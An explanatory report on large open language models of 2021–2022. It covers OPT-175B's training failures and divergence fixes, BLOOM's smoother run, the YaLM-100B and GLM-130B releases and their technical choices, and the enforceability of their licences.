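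Hardware failures caused many of the interruptions. All the GPUs in a large run must finish each step before the weights are updated, so a single failure stops the whole run. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

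The team replaced more than 100 machines in all. That was far more than the number of manual restarts, so they estimated that the software had restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. This estimate assumes roughly one bad machine per restart. At the usual eight GPUs per machine, 992 GPUs fill 124 machines, so the team replaced almost as many machines as it was using at any one time.

### What loss divergence is

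The engineers also had to deal with failures of the training itself. The loss is the model's prediction error, the number that training should bring down. After each batch of text, the program calculates a gradient, which tells it how the loss would change if it changed each parameter slightly. It then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

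The gradient is reliable only close to the current parameters. If a step is too long, the model can end up with worse predictions and a larger gradient, which makes the next step longer still, and the loss jumps. Often the loss comes down again quickly, and engineers call such a jump a spike. If the loss stays high or keeps climbing, the run has diverged and further training wastes money. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) instead uses "loss spike" only for a jump from which the loss fails to recover for some time, so different teams' spike counts may not be comparable.

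Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergence tended to come with two other changes. One was that the loss scale fell towards zero. They used float16, a number format that can't hold anything above 65,504 and rounds very small gradients to zero. To protect the small gradients, the software multiplies the loss by the loss scale before calculating them and divides it out afterwards. When a number overflows, the software skips the step and lowers the scale. If the scale keeps falling, the numbers are probably growing out of control.

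The engineers also saw the final layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, rise sharply. They used both signs to decide how far back to go, looking for a checkpoint where the scale factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations shrank.

Zhang and colleagues describe several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate | The run recovered and continued |
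| Clipping gradients at 0.3 instead of 1.0 | Training became more stable early in the run |
| Replacing the AdamW training method with plain SGD | Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back |
| Resetting the scale factor | The run recovered from some divergences |
| Installing a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software | Activations grew less and training ran faster |

Clipping limits the length of a step. If the gradient, treated as one long vector g, is longer than a limit c, the program shrinks it to that length without changing its direction:

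g becomes g × c / ‖g‖

A limit of 1.0 shrinks a gradient of length 3 to a third of its size, and a limit of 0.3 shrinks it to a tenth. Plain SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses the simple formula above, with the same learning rate for every parameter. AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients, and large language models seem to need this adjustment.

The learning rate may have caused some of the trouble, but it can't explain all of it. Meta planned a maximum of 1.2 × 10^−4 for OPT-175B, twice what OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so lowering it may partly have corrected a rate that was set too high. But Meta used a lower rate, 0.8 × 10^−4, for its 66-billion-parameter model, and Teague recorded that this model was even less stable.

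The team often changed one thing soon after another, so these were not controlled experiments. According to Teague's notes, it settled most questions by debate. Another group can learn from the logbook what is worth trying, but it is much weaker evidence of why something worked. At the same workshop, Google's engineers described a different remedy for spikes in PaLM's training. They found that spikes came with particular batches of text, so they restarted from before the spike and skipped those batches.

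### Half the time, or a little more

The published figures give a rough idea of how much time all this cost. Meta's project notes put OPT-175B's training at 4.3 × 10^23 operations, and Zhang and colleagues report a speed of up to 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU. Without interruptions, the run would have taken:

4.3 × 10^23 ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10^14) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34 days

The 34 days are close to the 33 the engineers had planned for. But the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, 63 days counting both dates, so 34 days is only 54% of the run. Zhang has elsewhere said it lasted 56 days, which would raise the share to 61%. Some sources put the GPU count at 1,024 instead of 992, which lowers both percentages by about two points. The extra 32 may have been spares, since Zhang said in her talk that the team had learned to keep some GPUs in reserve.

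The cluster was working for part of the other 29 days, so this share is not its uptime, though people often call it that. The engineers discarded some training each time they went back to an earlier checkpoint, and the GPUs sometimes ran below their top speed of 147 trillion operations per second. The calculation counts these losses as well as downtime, so it understates how long the machines were working.

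Meta's figure of 4.3 × 10^23 operations for OPT-175B is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23. Meta probably counted calculations that were repeated to save memory, as reported GPU speeds normally do. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, OPT-175B would have needed 3.15 × 10^23 operations if it trained on 300 billion tokens as planned. Recalculating intermediate results, as EleutherAI did for GPT-NeoX-20B, raises the count to about eight per parameter per token, which would give 4.2 × 10^23. OPT-175B therefore probably got about as much useful training as GPT-3.

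### Why BLOOM's run went more smoothly

BigScience's engineers had most of their trouble before the run began. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes two months of intense preparation. The new GPUs arrived at the last moment, and the engineers had to rush to finish and debug some of the software. Some faults, such as the program freezing, appeared only when they used all 48 machines at once.

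After that, training was "surprisingly smooth". One or two GPUs failed each week. The program saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure lost an hour and a half of training on average, and all the failures together lost one to two days. Several other problems, including a software bug and full disks, stopped the run for five to ten hours at a time. BigScience had allowed for such delays when it chose the model's size, and training finished on schedule. Usually one person monitored the run, and nobody had to be on call at night because the staff were spread across Europe and western Canada. The supercomputer's scheduling software let only the person who had started a job stop it, so the team built a switch that let colleagues stop it too.

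BLOOM used fewer GPUs than OPT-175B, but this explains only part of the difference. Per thousand GPUs, the OPT-175B run had about 12 hardware restarts a week, if Meta's estimate of the automatic ones is right, while BLOOM's had three to five failures. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that the training run for Meta's later 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or only about three a week per thousand GPUs. Meta's cluster in 2021 seems to have been unusually unreliable.

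Hugging Face credits much of the smooth training to bfloat16, which can represent larger numbers than float16 but with less precision, and some to the extra normalisation. The engineers had spent months on the earlier float16 trial and called it "a complete failure". According to Teague's notes, Meta's failure to use bfloat16 for OPT-175B was an oversight.

Two teams had trouble with float16 and one did well without it, which is fairly persuasive evidence against the format. But *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, from the online handbook ML Engineering, reports that the trial's initial random weights were also far too large, and that training kept failing within the first few thousand steps until the team noticed. Bfloat16 does not guarantee stability either. Foreman describes an 80-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that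 used bfloat16 and failed within 14 steps with each of three training methods. Foreman blames the format itself at that model's width, and recommends raising the learning rate slowly and clipping the gradients.

Foreman also lists "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM, which contradicts Hugging Face's account. The people who ran the training are the better source, and Foreman may have been thinking of the failed trial.

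### Did publishing logs become normal?

Publishing training logs did not become the norm after Meta released its logbook, although UC Irvine reported that Sameer Singh hoped such openness would. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists the six public training logs its authors knew of by February 2024. Two came from BigScience and one from Meta. Tsinghua University published a log in English and Chinese for GLM-130B, which it had stabilised with its own method. Hugging Face published one in 2023 for a model that handles images and text, and the financial company Bloomberg described its training run in a section of its paper. The list included no logs for Meta's LLaMA or Llama 2, or for any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

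The list was incomplete, since EleutherAI had also published its training charts. But *K2-V2* (2025), a report from MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, likewise complains that the training details of the most powerful models have become "black boxes". Companies have a reason to withhold these details, because a training log is more useful to competitors than to customers.

Some publications give totals for training faults instead of a log. Examples are the figures for Llama 3 and *L4* (2025), which analyses 428 failed training jobs on an unnamed company's platform. Such studies help engineers learn which faults are common, but they are less useful for working out what a team should have done at a particular moment, because they leave out the sequence of events.

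A few open projects have gone further than Meta did. Stanford's Marin project set out to share the whole scientific process behind a model (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*). Marin promised to cover its first model's training run "mistakes included". Outsiders could comment while the project was training its next model, which had 32 billion parameters. Marin recalled that when the loss spiked, some told the team it was doomed and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The engineers tightened the gradient clipping, which had helped Meta, and tried skipping outliers, but Marin reported that nothing made much difference. After about 70,000 steps the spikes became persistent, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). A remedy that seems reliable in one run may therefore fail in another, which is a good reason to publish more logs.

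Engineers have also automated much of the work that fills the OPT logbook. *LLM360 K2* (2025) still describes a team that swapped in machines from a reserve of four almost every week while training on 480 GPUs. Llama 3's run, by contrast, recovered from 99% of its failures automatically. Foreman gives a timed record of one failure in May 2026, when a job at Argonne stopped producing output after step 37 without an error message. After 30 minutes without output, a monitoring program shut the job down, and four seconds later the job was restarting with a different machine.

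Divergence is harder to eliminate through automation, and recent reports differ in how much they disclose about it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that three models, the largest with 400 billion parameters, finished training with "zero loss spikes". Readers need to know what the team counted as a spike and whether the count included training that was later discarded. When a team goes back to an earlier checkpoint, the final chart usually omits the discarded training, so an unstable run can look stable.

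*K2-Horizon* (2026) counts spikes in the discarded stretches of training too, and reports how much training was lost to restarts. In six of its runs, which kept the learning rate at its maximum for most of training, spikes occurred throughout, with only 43% to 67% of them in the first 40% of the run. In a much smaller model whose learning rate fell steadily, 91% of spikes occurred in the first 40%. The size of the gradient gave a useful warning only in the last ten steps before a spike, leaving engineers very little time to react.

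Researchers have begun to use public logs as data. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) collected 682 public runs, mainly to test whether language models could predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. The best models matched or beat standard curve-fitting, but no method reliably caught a failing run in advance, and all methods did much worse when the log had few entries. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) used the training records of Pythia, a later family of EleutherAI models, but found none for the two smallest models.

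Even a published log can disappear. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the hosting service no longer returned the log of one of the paper's own runs and that the local copy was missing, leaving only 74 recoverable loss measurements after step 19,000.

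## Why did Yandex and Tsinghua University release models of 100 billion parameters?

Yandex and Tsinghua University both argued that only a few large organisations could afford to build the biggest language models, and that everyone else needed access to them. Yandex released YaLM-100B on 23 June 2022, shortly before BLOOM came out, and Tsinghua announced GLM-130B on 4 August.

| | YaLM-100B | GLM-130B |
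|---|---|---|
| Languages | About 75% Russian, 25% English | About half Chinese, half English |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
| Hardware | 800 Nvidia A100 GPUs | 768 Nvidia A100 GPUs |
| Duration | About 65 days | 6 May to 3 July 2022 |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Access | Anyone could download it, for commercial use too | Download on request, for non-commercial research |

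Tsinghua trained GLM-130B with almost exactly as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Yandex trained YaLM-100B with a little over half as much. Both developers took most or all of their English text from the Pile, which EleutherAI had compiled, and their models were at least five times the size of any that EleutherAI trained.

### YaLM-100B and its missing scores

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, which gave it text that the volunteers lacked. According to a copy of the project's notes, Ecosyste.ms' *yalm-100b*, about half of the tokens came from web pages in the search index, which Yandex filtered from 100 terabytes down to one. It trained a program to recognise good pages, using pages linked in Russian tweets that had at least one reply. Another 12% of the tokens came from news and 10% from books.

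In a blog post quoted in Silicon Republic's *Russia's Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022), Yandex wrote that training such models took millions of dollars and years of work. It warned that "their growth could wane" without new research, and that the only remedy was to share good practice with other developers. Unlike EleutherAI, Yandex argued for release on the grounds of faster progress rather than safety. It also exaggerated the danger of stagnation, since large companies were investing heavily in language models at the time.

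Yandex published very little about how well YaLM 100B worked. The model's Hugging Face card, *YaLM 100B*, has only a few lines about its size and training, and the project's notes contain no test scores. Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) listed YaLM in *Language Models are Changing AI* among the models for which they knew of essentially no public results.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, the Stanford benchmark that ranked BLOOM and OPT-175B, and gave Yandex's YaLM its first serious independent test. The paper compares every pair of its 30 models on each task. YaLM was the more accurate model in fewer than 25% of its comparisons, which the paper calls "surprisingly poor". Among the models known to have more than 50 billion parameters, only YaLM missed the top ten.

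The paper suggests that YaLM did poorly because it was trained mainly on Russian. That is probably part of the reason, since its training data included only about 75 billion tokens of English, but BLOOM was trained on perhaps 110 billion and did much better. HELM was also an English benchmark, so anyone who wanted to know how good YaLM was in Russian, its main language, had to download 200 gigabytes and test it themselves.

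### China's earlier giants

Chinese developers had already built models with more parameters than GPT-3. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) described a family of Chinese-language models from Huawei with up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of the company's Ascend chips. They complained that GPT-3 was mostly English and that OpenAI limited access to it. But they had not yet decided whether to publish their own models or offer an API, and in the end only smaller versions came out.

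Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) unveiled in 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. That number is misleading because Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parts called experts, so most of the parameters are unused at any given step. In *GLM-130B*, a 2022 post, Tsinghua KEG, a university research group that had worked on Wu Dao, explained that the team had extended a 4.8-billion-parameter model with 480 experts. The group noted that such models did worse than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters. In December 2021 it decided to build an ordinary model, in Chinese and English, that "anyone, anywhere" could download.

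Nobody wanted to pay for a project of this size and give the result away. The Tsinghua group spent months adapting its code to Nvidia's chips and three kinds of Chinese chip on borrowed machines. On 26 April 2022 Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, offered the computing time, and training began ten days later.

### Filling in blanks

GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and YaLM all learned by predicting the next token. For the token at position t, the training procedure raises the probability

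p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

which depends only on the tokens before it. GLM-130B learned mainly by filling in blanks. The program cuts one or more stretches out of a text, puts a marker where each had been, and trains the model to restore them one token at a time. For token j of blank i, the probability is

p(s_(i,j) | the text around the blanks, the blanks already filled, s_(i,1), …, s_(i,j−1))

Tsinghua KEG gives the example of the line "Like a complete unknown, like a rolling stone" with "complete unknown" hidden. A next-token model would have to predict the hidden phrase from "Like a", while GLM-130B can also use the words that follow.

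This changes the attention step so that every token in the visible text can draw on every other, whereas GPT-3's tokens draw only on earlier ones. The model can therefore use the end of a passage to interpret its start. It still generates the tokens inside a blank in order, so it can write new text as well as fill gaps in existing text.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *GLM-130B* that in 30% of the training sequences they cut out short stretches, averaging three tokens and totalling 15% of the text. In the other 70% they hid everything after a random point, which is close to next-token prediction except that the model can read the opening in both directions. They also devoted 5% of the training tokens to tasks with written instructions, drawn from 74 datasets. After 20,000 steps, around two-fifths of the run, they found and corrected a mistake in this material, but noted that the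 model did not forget what it had learned from the faulty version.

GLM-130B's best-known result is 80.2% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The score is probably due to the model processing context in both directions. When the team let each token use only earlier ones, GLM-130B did about as well as GPT-3 and OPT-175B, though this comparison is a little unfair to it because it had not trained under that restriction.

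### Shrinking the gradients

More than 30 trial runs failed before the real one. The team used float16, the number format that had caused problems for Meta and BigScience, because bfloat16 took about 15% more memory in its tests and did not work on older GPUs, which many potential users had.

Zeng and colleagues noticed that the gradient usually shot up a few steps before a run collapsed. The source was usually the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into its first vector. Early in training its gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. They therefore replaced the table E with

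α × E + (1 − α) × stop(E)

where stop(E) contains the same numbers as E but the software treats them as fixed when it calculates gradients. The two parts add up to E, so the model's predictions stay the same. Only the first part passes a gradient back, which multiplies the table's gradient by α. With α = 0.1, it shrinks to a tenth.

One likely reason this helps is that gradient clipping scales down the whole model's gradient at once, so a huge gradient in the embedding layer also shrinks the updates to every other layer. Without clipping, a constant factor should make little difference, because AdamW's adjustment of each parameter's step would largely cancel it.

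The final run diverged only three times, all late in training, and further shrinking helped it recover. According to the project's timeline, the team lowered α from 1 to 0.1 in response to late spikes. An α of 1 means no shrinking, so it is unclear how much of the run used the method. According to the timeline, switching to more precise arithmetic in part of the attention step also helped. The team had also changed how the layers normalise their vectors. It had tried BigScience's extra normalisation and found it almost equivalent to shrinking, but BigScience's experiments had shown that it reduced accuracy.

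### Running on gaming cards

The Tsinghua group chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 260 gigabytes, still far too much for most universities. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the group published a version on 24 August 2022 that stores each weight in four bits, a quarter of the original size.

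Four bits can represent only 16 values. If the weights in a block range from −r to r, 16 evenly spaced values lie 2r/15 apart, and rounding a weight to the nearest one moves it by up to r/15. A few unusually large weights therefore make the rounding coarser for all the others in the block. Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-130B's weights were close together, while those in some of BLOOM's layers were much more spread out, which they thought was why the same rounding did not work for BLOOM. They left the activations, the numbers passed between layers, in float16 because about 30% of them were outliers.

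The compressed version of GLM-130B needed about 70 gigabytes of memory and ran on four RTX 3090 gaming cards. It took 8.2 seconds to write 128 tokens on them, about twice as long as on eight A100s. Compression lowered its score on LAMBADA by 0.7 points and did not lower its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. For researchers with little money, being able to run the model on gaming cards mattered more than another point or two on a benchmark. Few laboratories had the hardware for OPT-175B, and YaLM needed about 200 gigabytes of GPU memory.

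### Was GLM-130B better than GPT-3?

Zeng and colleagues report that GLM-130B was at least as good as GPT-3 on a wide range of English tests. The LAMBADA scores below for OPT-175B and BLOOM, and the MMLU score for BLOOM, were calculated from GLM-130B's reported leads over those models.

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, no examples (%) | 80.2 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 67.2 |
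| MMLU, five examples (%) | 44.8 | 43.9 | not given | 32.1 |
| BIG-bench-lite (24 varied tasks), no examples | 13.3 | 4.4 | not given | not given |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 15.1 | 13.2 | not given | not given |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes, lower is better) | 65.8 | 67.2 | 69.5 | not given |

The team measured its own model and ran BLOOM on MMLU, but copied most of the other scores, so small leads are unreliable. The paper gives GLM-130B's LAMBADA lead over GPT-3 as 5.0 points in one place and 4.0 in its table. The larger figure would fit the 75.2% that EleutherAI measured for GPT-3, and the smaller one would fit OpenAI's own 76.2%. A 0.9-point lead on MMLU is too small to show that GLM-130B is better, given how much the scoring method can change the results. BLOOM's MMLU results also include a score of 1% on college computer science, where guessing would get 25%, so there was an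 error in either the test or the table.

GLM-130B's advantage was largest when the prompt contained no examples. On BIG-bench-lite, it led GPT-3 by about nine points without examples, but by only two when the prompt contained three, even though GPT-3 had become famous for learning from examples. The team suspected that GLM-130B had learned to do without examples because none of the instruction tasks in its training included them.

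The team used other people's scores for OPT-175B because, according to a footnote, Meta had left its applications for access unapproved for months. The applicants were published university researchers, the kind Meta had said it would favour, and they were building a competing open model. Meta may just have been slow, but the delay prevented the kind of outside testing that its access process was supposed to allow.

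In Chinese, the team compared GLM-130B with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model from the search company Baidu with twice as many parameters. GLM-130B scored higher on all 12 tests, by an average of 24 points on one set and 13 on another. The team was more lenient in choosing Chinese tests than English ones. It included Chinese tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but had excluded English tests of the same skill because the instruction tasks might have prepared the model for them.

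HELM supports a weaker version of the claim. Bommasani and colleagues ranked GLM-130B among the ten most accurate models they tested, but found that it, OPT-175B and BLOOM all trailed the best closed models, including a newer version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

### Stated reasons and possible motives

Tsinghua's stated reasons resemble EleutherAI's. Zeng and colleagues argue that governments and large corporations might misuse language models, and that others can't recognise or counter the harm without access to the models. They wanted researchers to study the model's internal workings and develop ways to detect machine-written text. They also hoped small companies would run GLM-130B on their own hardware instead of paying for an API, but its licence ruled this out by allowing only non-commercial research (ScanCode LicenseDB, *The GLM-130B License*).

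The request form was less selective than Meta's. The paper describes it as a way to make applicants promise not to harm society, and doesn't mention their credentials when describing the form.

It is easy to think of less public-spirited motives, but the evidence for them varies:

| Possible motive | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Zhipu's commercial interest | Good. Zhipu paid for the computing, and a chatbot built on GLM-130B followed within a year |
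| Prestige | Some. Yandex advertised its model as the largest of its kind open to commercial use, and Tsinghua set out to match GPT-3 |
| Independence from US services | Some for Tsinghua, which complained that most of the world could not use GPT-3. None in Yandex's quoted statements |
| Recruitment | Weak. Tsinghua invited collaborators and sought sponsors for more training, but neither developer mentioned hiring |
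| Repairing Yandex's position after the invasion of Ukraine | Only the timing |

Any independence was partial, since both models depended on American GPUs and on software from Microsoft and Nvidia.

Neither The Hindu nor Silicon Republic connected Yandex's release with the company's troubles after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, though the timing invites suspicion. The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model* reported that since the invasion Yandex had made a quarterly loss, warned about sanctions and lost its chief executive and his deputy. The chief executive had resigned in the month of the release, after the European Union sanctioned him. Sharing the model with researchers around the world might have earned Yandex some goodwill, but Meta had made a similar announcement seven weeks earlier without any such pressure.

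### From GLM-130B to Zhipu's later models

GLM-130B mattered most as the basis for the chatbot ChatGLM. *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Dong, 2023) describes how the developers made the chatbot by fine-tuning GLM-130B to follow instructions. In March 2023 they kept the large chatbot as an online service but released the weights of a 6-billion-parameter version, which needed only 6 gigabytes of GPU memory.

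Zhipu, the start-up that had paid for a research model with a non-commercial licence, loosened its terms over time. The licence for its later GLM-4 models, posted on Hugging Face, allowed free academic research and let companies use the models commercially if they registered. In 2025 Zhipu, by then also calling itself Z.ai, released GLM-4.5, one of its main models, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use without registration.

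## What did the licences allow and forbid, and could they be enforced?

The licences for models released in 2021 and 2022 ranged from research-only terms to the MIT licence. Zhipu took three years to move from one to the other. EleutherAI used the MIT licence for GPT-Neo and Apache 2.0 for its two later models, and Yandex used Apache 2.0 for YaLM-100B. Both are standard open-source software licences that let anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the legal notices. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that neither licence restricts what people use the work for.

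Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allows only noncommercial research. It forbids using the model for military or nuclear purposes, biometric processing or surveillance, "including any research or development relating to surveillance". The same limits apply to any text the model produces. Tsinghua's terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, are much shorter and vaguer. They forbid commercial, military and illegal uses, as well as any act that may "harm the public interest of society".

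BigScience wrote a new kind of licence for BLOOM, the Responsible AI License (RAIL). It let anyone use, change or sell the model, or run it as an online service, except for a list of forbidden uses (BigScience, 2022). In August 2022 BigScience adapted the text into OpenRAIL-M, a general licence for other developers' models. Its list of forbidden uses has 13 entries (BigScience, 2022). Some concern obvious abuses, such as harassment and harming minors. Others would affect quite ordinary products, because they forbid giving medical advice and publishing machine-written text anywhere without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The list omits weapons and military use, which Meta and Tsinghua both ruled out.

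| | MIT and Apache 2.0 (EleutherAI, Yandex) | OPT-175B agreement (Meta) | BigScience RAIL v1.0 (BLOOM) | GLM-130B licence (Tsinghua) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Other forbidden uses | None | Military, nuclear, surveillance, biometric, unlawful | A list, including unlawful use, harmful falsehoods, medical advice and predicting crime | Military, illegal, or against China's "national security and national unity", the public interest or people's rights |
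| Sharing copies | Allowed, with the notices | Allowed for noncommercial research, with the agreement attached | Allowed, if the sharer binds later users to the same bans | Unclear: the licence grants only a right to "use", but copies must carry its notice |
| Withdrawing permission | Apache: no. MIT: no clause | At any time, and automatically after a breach | Copyright licence is "irrevocable" | "Revocable" |
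| Law and court | None named | California | None named | China, a Beijing district court |

### One product under four licences

The licences for GPT-NeoX-20B and YaLM-100B allow a company, for example, to fine-tune either model to answer patients' questions and sell the result to clinics, although medical regulators might forbid it.

A company that sells a product built on OPT-175B breaches Meta's agreement and loses its right to use the model, but giving the product away for medical research would not have that result. The agreement doesn't forbid uses that could injure people, but users take on the risk and must cover Meta's losses if somebody sues. GLM-130B's terms also forbid selling such a product, and a free service for patients would probably fall outside the "research purposes" they allow.

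BLOOM's licence allows the company to sell its product but not to use it to provide medical advice. The ban still applies if the company fine-tunes the model, because the licence covers models derived from BLOOM. According to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the licence's definition of derived models includes those made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. The ban has no exceptions, so it applies even under a doctor's supervision.

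The pass-on clause requires anyone who distributes the model to forbid the same uses in their own contracts, as "an enforceable provision". The company would therefore have to forbid the clinics to use the product for the purpose it was sold to them for.

Borderline products, such as an app that explains symptoms in general terms, are harder to judge. In its compliance guide, the *BigScience RAIL Guide*, the South Korean telephone company SK Telecom tells developers to have an expert review uses on the edge of medical or psychological advice, and to put the same or equivalent restrictions on any model they fine-tune from BLOOM. This is modest evidence that the licence can influence careful companies without anyone going to court, though it is unlikely to influence spammers.

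### Copyright, contract and who could sue

If the company ignored BLOOM's licence, BigScience could try to sue under copyright or contract law. A copyright licence permits copying on certain conditions. Someone who copies the work without meeting them infringes the copyright, and a court can order them to stop. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court accepted that open-source terms could be conditions of this kind. But courts distinguish conditions from promises, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. To count as a condition, a term must be closely connected to the rights that copyright gives, such as the right to copy. A ban on medical advice restricts what somebody does with the model after copying it, so a court might well treat it as a promise.

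The larger problem is that copyright may not protect the weights at all. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that under American law it probably does not. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Henderson and Lemley compare the developers' choice of data and method to giving an artist instructions, which does not make someone the author of the picture. Copyright also excludes purely functional things, such as procedures and methods of operation.

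Copyright protects a program's machine code, even though that is also just a string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights, unlike machine code, are not a translation of something a programmer wrote. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of the training text, most of which belongs to other people. The software that runs a model may well have copyright, but users can easily replace it. BigScience could not have relied on that copyright anyway, because it had released BLOOM's code under ordinary open-source terms.

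I find this argument convincing for the United States.

 

European law also protects some databases in their own right, which might give a European developer another argument.

A contract does not depend on copyright, but it binds only people who agreed to it. American courts usually require little more than a visible notice of the terms to find agreement. However, people often upload copies of open models elsewhere without the terms, and anyone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to them. The pass-on clause is meant to prevent this by requiring each recipient to bind the next. If a recipient fails to do so, BigScience would have a claim against that person but probably none against the people who got the model from them.

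Some American courts also reject contract claims that merely recreate copyright protection that Congress has not granted. An influential 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, allowed such contracts in nearly all cases, but Henderson and Lemley see a recent shift the other way in several federal appeals courts. A ban on medical advice resembles copyright less than a ban on copying does, so it might be more likely to be upheld.

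It is also unclear who would sue over a breach of BLOOM's licence. The licence is an agreement with "the participants of BigScience", who never formed a legal entity, so a claimant would first have to show which participants held any rights. Meta was much better placed to sue, because it was a single company with lawyers, its agreement named a court, and it had a list of the people to whom it had sent OPT-175B. However, Meta's agreement covers programs, algorithms and software without mentioning weights, while the BigScience and Tsinghua licences explicitly include the parameters. Meta's agreement also gives outsiders no rights, so a patient harmed by bad advice from the model would have to rely on ordinary negligence or consumer law.

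BigScience also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it had no practical way to do so.

### Can a licence be open and still forbid some uses?

BigScience's licence aims at both "an open and permissive character" and responsible use, and the project generally described BLOOM as "open-access" rather than open source. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis defended this approach in a 2023 article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, arguing that developers worried about misuse had previously had little choice but to close access, which discouraged open innovation. McDuff and colleagues add that a developer often knows a model's weaknesses better than a legislator does. A translation program that makes many mistakes may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical documents, and a developer can use a licence to allow the first use and forbid the second without waiting for a new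 law.

Open-source advocates objected that this is not what "open" means. Under the Open Source Initiative's long-standing definition for software, a licence may not exclude any field of use. BLOOM's, Meta's and Tsinghua's licences fail that test, leaving only EleutherAI's and Yandex's. The rule also has a practical purpose, because developers combine code from many projects. McDuff and colleagues accept that someone whose work includes code under the GPL, a common open-source licence, may be unable to release it under OpenRAIL.

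Others doubted that the bans would work. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that use restrictions are ineffective. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asked whether developers wanted to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it". The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, was still objecting in April 2026, when it called RAIL "nonfree and unethical", according to wxie (2026), in *RAIL*. In a passage quoted on Slashdot, the foundation complained that these licences do not require developers to provide the training data or source code that users need to control a model.

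EleutherAI's permissive terms follow from its wider case for release, since a list of banned uses would not stop dangerous actors who could build their own models. But these terms gave EleutherAI no legal grounds to object when somebody fine-tuned GPT-J on 4chan posts in 2022. A RAIL licence would have provided grounds, though perhaps not enough to win a case.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. It keeps the freedom to use a system for any purpose and also requires the training code, the weights and, where possible, the data. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) notes that very few models meet it. BLOOM fails because of its licence, even though BigScience disclosed far more about its data than most developers.

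A commenter in the initiative's forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* agreed that BLOOMZ, the fine-tuned version of BLOOM, should not count as open source, but was more concerned that the French company Mistral could release weights under Apache 2.0 without disclosing any of the training data. This is a fair criticism of judging openness by the licence alone. BLOOM is more useful than Mistral's model for studying where a model's behaviour comes from, though Mistral's is the better choice for building a medical product.

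### How far the restrictions spread

OpenRAIL-M spread mainly through images. Stable Diffusion came with a version of it in August 2022, and people who fine-tuned that image generator had to keep the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues counted the licences on Hugging Face:

| Date | Models with RAIL licences | Share of models that have a licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
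| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| May 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

The last count is the share multiplied by the total of almost 650,000 licensed models. The number of RAIL models nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while their share halved. The 2025 study seems to use a broader definition of RAIL, so the real fall in share may be larger. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share. The number also overstates how many developers chose these terms, since many inherited them from Stable Diffusion.

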